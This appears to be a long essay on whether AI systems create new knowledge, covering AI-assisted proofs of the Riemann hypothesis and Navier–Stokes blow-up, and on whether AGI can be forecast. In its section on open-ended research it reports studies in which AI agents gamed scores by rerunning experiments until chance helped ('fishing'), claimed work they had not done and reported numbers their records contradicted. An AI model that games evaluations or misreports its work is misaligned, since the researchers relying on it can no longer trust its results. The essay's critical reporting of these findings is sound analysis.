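If builders can't tell from a machine's workings whether it is generally intelligent, what it produces matters more. People who think current methods will suffice expect AI to be creating knowledge already on problems whose answers a computer can check, and to do so soon on others. Those who think new ideas are needed expect AI to succeed mostly on checkable problems until someone finds those ideas. Deutsch's view implies that today's systems produce no new explanations, and in 2024 he did not expect them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Smith and Jaeger both think no program can be generally intelligent, but Smith ruled out success at anything creative, while Jaeger could call almost any achievement mimicry.

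### Where the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case for people who doubt that AI creates new knowledge, and Levent Alpöge has described which ideas were his and which were Claude's. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If that is true, the number of primes below any given number stays close to a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, about 130 fewer than the estimate, and the hypothesis guarantees an error of no more than about 550.

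An Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the problem in the summer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of the model failed but made unexpected progress on a related question. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

The November proof adapts an argument from a neighbouring field, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago. The argument, due to Sergei Stepanov, limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. "Ten times over" means, roughly,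 that the polynomial and its first nine derivatives are all zero there. But nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number such as 7, so the argument did not seem to carry over to ordinary primes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the next step. Alpöge wanted to combine two different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching setting for the real problem. This led them to *theta lifts*, which carry a highly symmetrical function from one mathematical setting to another. In a long chain of lifts, each lift could imitate one of the repeated zeros in Stepanov's argument. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the prime powers up to X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens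 of moments like it.

So a person chose the problem, saw the analogy and supplied the starting ideas, and the model supplied an essential idea the person had not had. This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that made the model. The starting ideas may also have come partly from AI, since Alpöge's own timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result connected with Stepanov's method. The timeline ends with the full proof 41 days later.

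Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed what to ask about any such proof:

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
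3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

On the first question, two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem matched the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four further checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel accepted the proof.

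The proof is therefore correct, but people do not yet understand it. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide, which deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November a version of the Lean proof appeared with 76,000 lines instead of 17 million, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. The shorter proof should be easier to study, and Alpöge had predicted that simplifications would come quickly.

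### Fluid equations and a dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow of fluid can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved in September that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reported the next day that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of exploiting leaked details of their work.

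The researchers were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished results. OpenAI denies having seen the work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that on the day of the announcement Buckmaster and Alpöge had published proofs that a computer could check, while OpenAI had only told reporters about its own. (The company published its Lean proof too.)

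The earlier history matters at least as much as the alleged leak in determining where the knowledge came from. The mathematician Terence Tao traces Buckmaster and Alpöge's work to an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published (Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*). In a shorter post, Tao (2026) explains how the approach works. One starts with a flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The slower flow makes the ripple grow exponentially until it dominates. One then adds a still finer ripple, and so on. If each round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into twice the time of the first.

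Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could do this only with a force that was not perfectly smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge, with what Tao calls "significant AI input", did it with a smooth force for several equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. If OpenAI's agents used the same approach, as Buckmaster believes, then the basic idea was human and the agents extended it to fluids with viscosity, which was enough to solve a Millennium Prize problem.

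On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that blow-up can happen with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes this as a stronger result than OpenAI's. Specialists again already knew the strategy, which Tao (2026) outlines in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It is to use a computer to find a flow that very nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close by. AI did much of the work of carrying this out.

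### Algorithms, physics and biology

Two other results come from computer science, and both have proofs in Lean. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The statement had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Both multiply entries from different rows and columns and add up the products, but the determinant first gives half the products a minus sign. Because of cancellations, a computer can find the determinant of a 20-by-20 table in a few thousand steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 20 million, and the number roughly doubles with every extra row. The new theorem establishes that, for any method using only additions and multiplications,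 the number of steps must grow faster for the permanent than for the determinant as the table gets larger.

The other result contradicted expert expectations. The Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies, and since 1965 the standard method has taken about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer, both for the transform and for multiplying whole numbers (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The mathematician David Harvey noted that researchers had widely believed that *n* log *n* was the limit for multiplication. In November the company proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, the transform can be done in about *n*√(log *n*) steps and that no method can do better (Maier, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, 2026). Ignoring constant factors, a million measurements need about 4.5 million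 steps instead of 20 million.

Alpöge had similarly used Claude Fable 5 in July to refute the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture, from 1939, gives a condition under which polynomial formulas that turn one set of numbers into another would always have a polynomial inverse. Checking a counterexample takes only a calculation, and mathematicians had verified this one by the next morning (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

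*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics research calculations that would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average. In several cases where the AI and human answers first disagreed, the error was in the human solution. One problem required the agent to find a paper about black strings (stretched-out black holes) in five dimensions, rework its equations for four dimensions, and solve them numerically near points where ordinary methods fail.

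All 50 were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, which involve applying known techniques to a slightly new case. They write that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and offer a plausible reason. Physicists have to construct a theory, ask the right questions about it, and turn those questions into calculations before they have a problem with a checkable answer.

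The best-known case in biology is less clear than any of these. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

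Two groups can find the same thing in the same public databases. Whoever found the enzymes first, the discovery is an observation that needs explaining, because in early October nobody, including the agents, knew what the enzymes do.

### Is this conjecture and criticism?

An AI system that writes many attempted proofs and keeps those that Lean accepts closely follows the process Popper described. In his account, a guess can come from anywhere, as long as something can show that it is wrong. Claude's chain of √X lifts was a guess that, as far as anyone knows, went beyond anything in the literature, and it survived the strictest criticism available.

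People have also used AI to criticise human ideas. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

However, people chose all the famous problems. That is an important limit on what the systems have shown, but a poor reason to deny that they created knowledge. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem about 350 years after Fermat stated it, and nobody thinks less of the proof because he did not think of the question. Claude's attempt in the summer also showed a small sign of flexibility, as it ended up answering a different question from the one the staff member had set.

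People also set the standard of success. Buckmaster called the September results "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote the remark and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The comparison fits the checking of proofs well, because Lean can settle whether a proof is valid just as the rules of chess settle who has won. But no program can yet recognise a good explanation of dark matter, Deutsch's example.

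The most serious objection is that a proof may not explain anything. The whole numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2, so the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. One can prove the formula by checking that it holds for 1 and that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. This shows that the formula is right but not where it comes from. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on explains the total, because it gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. A proof in 17 million lines could show that a result is true without explaining why.

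Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that weather forecasters don't need the answer, because their computer models of fluids already work well. Most of the value of such a problem is in the ideas people develop to solve it.

Tao ranks the three results of 20 November 2026 by how well people have understood them. The proof for the Euler equations is readable, the one for Navier–Stokes needs more work, and the one for the Riemann hypothesis existed only as code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The theorem is still proved, but readers of the written proof don't learn the argument that the computer checked.

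Even so, at least one of these proofs seems to contain an explanation. The chain of lifts shows why Stepanov's argument can work for ordinary primes, because it provides a substitute for repeated zeros. It also seems to meet Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary. After reporting the length Claude suggested, Alpöge added, "And yet, what else could it be?" That reaction suggests an understanding of why other lengths wouldn't work. Specialists still have to confirm that the proof depends on this idea, but it looks much more like the pairing of 1 with 100 than like a mechanical check.

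AI systems, working with people, have therefore created new mathematical knowledge, probably including some explanatory knowledge. Yates (2026) goes further in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* and thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest mental activity. AI may have overtaken people at proving theorems, but nobody has shown that it has done so at deciding which theorems are worth proving.

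### Research without a checker

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but argue that most evaluations of it measure only performance on verifiable tasks.

Their main evidence is a study all three worked on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear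 rejections.

The agents' failures are more informative than their scores. The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. In Popper's terms, the criticism was often correct but did not lead to better guesses. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried one of the questions with different software, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

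The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Two larger or more objective tests point the same way, though:

- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a new way of training models, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published. The better of the two agents achieved 15% of the human method's gains once they allowed for its slower training. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a good score, and one described this in its own notes as fishing.
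- Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had ten scientists set 15 follow-up projects to existing papers and state what a successful one must achieve. Nine agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the check for integrity, most often because they claimed work that the agent had not done or reported numbers that its records contradicted.

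These agents failed even though people had chosen the question and, in the third study, the agents also had a written list of requirements. Lee and colleagues' standard is strict, since a paper fails if it misses one condition, and an AI model did the grading. But invented results are a fault by any standard. A mathematician can let an agent make many false claims because Lean will catch them all, whereas in most sciences a person has to catch them, which can take longer than doing the work.

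It is less clear that the gap is growing, because these tests are new and showing growth would require measuring both kinds of task repeatedly. The limited evidence on change over time suggests that open-ended work is improving too. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on 6 of its 15 papers and the newer GPT-6 Astra on 11, although Astra was also the grader. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, and METR's staff saw a clear improvement over a year in the tests that models designed. Performance on checkable problems may simply have risen faster.

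The comparison isn't quite fair either, since some of the gap may come from unequal resources and guidance. The agents in these studies were models that anyone could use, on budgets of a few thousand dollars. OpenAI used thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge is a leading number theorist who worked with a model that Anthropic has not released. But more agents help most when there is a way to identify which one succeeded, so a larger budget would probably help less with open-ended work.

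### What would settle the matter

The most convincing evidence would come from an empirical science. A system would find a problem that nobody had given it, propose an explanation, and derive a prediction that surprised specialists. A laboratory would confirm the prediction, and researchers would start using the explanation in their own work. The arguments over credit suggest that there should also be a full record of who proposed what, and that nobody should have shared related unpublished findings with the system the way the Copenhagen team did.

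Waiting for experts to adopt an explanation is a slow test. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, but most geologists accepted it only in the 1960s, after others found evidence of how the sea floor spreads. Experts might also take years to recognize a machine's first good explanation. The enzyme system offers a quicker test, though a smaller one because people chose the search. If agents can work out what the enzymes do for bacteria and why they are built that way, biologists can check the answer within months.

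Continued failure would also be evidence. Suppose later models can prove nearly any theorem people ask for, and have budgets like OpenAI's for Navier–Stokes, but the people who wrote the unpublished papers still reject the models' attempts year after year. It would then be hard to argue that more training of the present kind is enough, and the case that an idea is missing would be much stronger. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, so the first results of this kind may come soon.

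## Can the arrival of AGI be forecast?

When agents will pass such tests depends partly on ideas that nobody has had yet. Karl Popper argued that science cannot predict them. If he was right, that counts against any confident date for AGI, whether early or late.

### Popper's argument

Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks "historicism", his name for the belief that a science of society can work out where history is heading. Marx's prediction that capitalism would collapse was a main target. The preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, gives the argument in five steps:

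1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can't be a scientific theory of history that serves as a basis for such predictions.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore a mistake.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper's reason for it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

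Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people don't have yet, but this doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, a professor could tell students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, without showing that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is correct, but it matters little here, because the article also expects people to keep making discoveries nobody foresaw.

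People can sometimes predict a discovery without knowing how it will work. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Similarly, someone in 2024 could have had good reasons to expect AI to solve a famous mathematical problem soon, without knowing the proof. Dates are harder to predict because the time a discovery takes depends on steps that nobody has identified. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

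Popper ruled out historical prediction only as far as new knowledge affects the outcome, and thought social scientists could still predict what would happen if certain conditions held. His argument is therefore weak against forecasting a date for AGI if current methods are enough, but strong if AGI needs a new theory of knowledge, as Deutsch thinks.

### Prediction and prophecy

Popper distinguished conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will follow", from unconditional prophecies, which announce Y. Astronomers can announce the date of an eclipse, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought this was a special case because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, unlike modern society.

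Deutsch makes a slightly different distinction, between predictions, which follow from good explanations, and prophecies, which claim to know what nobody can know yet. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he imagines someone in 1900 forecasting how people would produce energy. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could be a source of power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew about nuclear energy could have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because nobody in 1900 could have foreseen the movement against nuclear power.

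Walker asked about a passage in Deutsch's book that seemed to say people would defeat ageing within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had written that humans would solve the problem within X years, that was a prophecy and he should not have put it that way. By this standard, "AGI by 2030" and "no AGI this century" are both prophecies.

Deutsch thinks that giving a probability instead of a date doesn't help. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* that noah's notes reproduce, he says that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. He accepts probabilities that come from an explanation, such as the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI research from which to calculate a 50% chance of AGI by 2050.

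Several Bayesians answered Deutsch in the comments on *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, a LessWrong post about a talk he gave in 2011. One imagined forcing people to bet on an event at given odds but letting them choose a side. As the odds change, everyone eventually switches sides, and the switching point reveals a probability. This shows that people can always produce a number, but the number need not be informative, since someone who knows nothing about AI also has a switching point. A record of past forecasts is better evidence that a forecaster's numbers are informative. If the events to which a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five, the numbers contain information, whatever their philosophical status.

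Some of Deutsch's followers are stricter about prediction than he is. According to *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Brett Hall holds that all predictions involving people are prophecies. But Deutsch told Walker that he admired a book that had predicted the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984. He said it gave explanatory arguments and was only five years out. An argument like that can be a much better guide to whether something will happen than to when.

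### Many small advances or one missing insight

Progress can be regular even when nobody knows the ideas that will produce it. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, although no engineer in 1975 could have described how factories would make the chips of 2005. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used the earlier part of the cost records for 53 technologies to forecast the later part. The errors grew with the length of the forecast by about as much as their statistical model predicted. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

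Such trends are regular because they are the sum of many small advances. Suppose two projects each take ten years on average. The first needs 100 small advances, one after another, which take about five weeks each on average. Some take longer and some less, but the differences largely cancel out, so the project has an 80% chance of taking between 8.7 and 11.3 years. The second project needs a single insight, which has the same chance of coming each year until it does. It has a 10% chance of finishing within 13 months and a 10% chance of taking more than 23 years. Small advances are also easier to replace, since engineers who fail to improve one part of a system can often improve another.

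Popper would add that a trend, unlike a law of nature, describes one stretch of history and can end when the conditions behind it change. The growth in training, for instance, depends on budgets that can't keep multiplying for long. Other trends continue partly because people believe in them. Gordon Moore, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called the transistor trend he first described "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to it. Forecasts of AGI could likewise speed its arrival by attracting money and talent, or delay it by persuading governments to slow development.

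A trend can therefore be a good guide to next year's test scores. To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster also has to know which point on the trend corresponds to AGI. If AGI needs a still-undiscovered way to keep learning, the trend shows only when the other parts will be ready.

### Early promises

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away, though Minsky later said it had misquoted him. Simon and Allen Newell had made a more exact prediction in 1958, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

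In *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined several well-known predictions about AI, including those in the 1955 proposal that named the field and in Hubert Dreyfus's critique of AI. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than unaided judgement. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third of these put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made.

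Sarma and colleagues repeat another result from that collection, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. This result does not hold, because in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the comparison was based on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken a column about how people reached their predictions for one showing who was an expert, and they accepted the correction.

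According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from 50 years to seven. The habit of saying "about twenty years" doesn't explain this change either, since it would have pushed the date back each year. Forecasters may, however, have overreacted to impressive products.

### How recent forecasts turned out

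AI now changes fast enough that many forecasts about it can be checked within a year or two. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and others to predict several results for the end of that year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
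| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

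The forecasts of test scores were good, though the nearly perfect one for FrontierMath involved some luck, because forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model were about 30% too low and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did, so respondents were overconfident about revenue.

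These forecasters expected unusually fast progress, and half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. Groups with more typical expectations were less accurate about the period that followed. In his October 2026 review, Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

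Todd also checked his own forecasts and found that AI had improved faster than he predicted. After joining the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% a year earlier. His forecasts on both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's. Earlier forecasters had also underestimated progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected AI to score about 13% by June 2022, and it scored 50%.

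Todd says one cause was uncertainty about which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon seems to have gone wrong in a similar way. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, as METR originally estimated. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes. Doubling every four months from the same starting point would give about 6.4 hours by December, close to the six hours Todd predicted.

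The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, and the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's agents did it in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict such a result, and Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but when thousands of people make predictions, some will be right by luck.

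This miss supports Popper's claim that the growth of knowledge is hard to foresee. It does not support confidence that AGI is far away, because the result came 28 years earlier than forecast. Deutsch erred in the same direction when he thought a chatbot as good as ChatGPT would take decades.

*AI 2027* has been more accurate than most forecasts, though many readers considered it wildly aggressive. Todd cites an AI Futures Project estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event it places one year after its publication in April 2025 would take 13 to 17 months. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which has the leading AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

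Stretching the rest of the story by the same factor would move the events it sets at the end of 2027 to between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the later chapters depend on AI greatly accelerating AI research, and events so far have hardly tested that assumption.

Simon's forecast was decades too early and most recent forecasters erred by years in the other direction, so no single correction, such as adding twenty years or halving the wait, works for every forecast.

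### RAND's assessment of the methods

Language models drafted most of the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, who directed, checked and revised the text. It rates six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Rating | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AGI may need more than computing power |
| Investment by large companies | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and participants may be biased |
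| Scaling laws | Medium | They may not hold for new methods or larger models |
| Particular dates for AGI | Low | Nobody has a track record |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Specialists from different fields disagree |

The ratings concern how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well it predicts AGI. Even by that standard, "high" seems generous for the movement towards earlier dates. Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved the same way, but the people behind them read one another's work, and Sarma and colleagues warn elsewhere that shared social networks can produce shared errors. Investment isn't independent evidence either, because the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest forecasts. A company may also spend heavily only because it fears a rival will build AGI first.

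The review is rightly cautious about models that try to date AGI from computing power. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, estimated how much computation the human brain does and when developers could afford a comparable amount. Its median date was about 2050. Estimates of the brain's computation differ enormously. If two of them differ by a factor of 10,000, the choice between them moves the date by less than six years when the computing power used in training grows fivefold every year, but by about 23 years if growth slows to 50% a year. A deeper weakness is that nobody has shown that a machine with as much computing power as a brain would be as intelligent as a person.

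The review calls the survey that gave 2047 for HLMI the most recent large one and cites a 2025 journal article, which could mislead readers because the surveyed researchers answered in October 2023. At one point it also describes HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, an easier standard that comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. That wording makes the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation look less surprising than it is.

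### Why good test forecasts may not date AGI

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting test scores. The second group did slightly better, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI explains that people like them can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally probable under two views does not change their relative odds. The FrontierMath score of 40.7% therefore did not help settle an argument between two people who had both expected it.

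High scores can also exaggerate progress, because developers train their models to do well on well-known tests. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. That is a reason for caution about the 94%, but it can't explain proofs of open problems, which had no existing solutions.

AGI also depends on a system's weakest abilities, but most tests measure its strong ones. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the last 20% requires. Forecasting skill may not help much in judging which is true. In a tournament on catastrophic risks, superforecasters and specialists argued for months and still disagreed substantially about the danger from AI.

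### Forecasts that can be scored

Others can score a forecast only if it includes an exact event, a deadline, a probability and a way to decide what happened. "AGI is two to three years away" gives a rough deadline but no probability, and often there is no agreed definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI meets all four conditions, because the panel will decide the outcome by vote, but the answer may not be known for decades.

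Waiting to see whether AGI arrives is a slow way to compare forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 1%. If the year passes without AGI, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

Questions about earlier events work better, provided the rival views give different answers. One such question is whether, by the end of 2028, an agent given $3,000 and the central question of an unpublished paper will write a paper that the human authors would accept. Someone who thinks current methods are enough might say 70%, while someone who thinks an idea is missing might say 20%. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so if an agent succeeds, the first person does better,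 with 0.09 against 0.64.

One such result would favour the first view by 3.5 to 1, which is far from decisive. If each person repeated their probability for ten independent questions and seven of the events happened, the evidence would favour the first view by about 340 to 1. Real questions about AI are not independent, because a single new method might settle several at once. A good set would therefore cover very different abilities, such as learning a job over several months, running a laboratory experiment and doing housework in an unfamiliar home.

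Forecasters can also make conditional predictions, which Popper thought science could provide. Sarma and colleagues want more questions about how the dates would change with investment or policy, because a government learns little from a probability that doesn't depend on the government's actions. For example, a forecaster could predict how fast the time horizon will grow if spending on training stops rising. Others can score that forecast only if spending does stop rising, but they can see the assumption behind the date much sooner.

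Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to arrive late should reconsider if AI systems come to do more than half of AI research. People who expect it soon need a comparable test, such as whether agents go two years without getting better at open-ended research despite much larger budgets.
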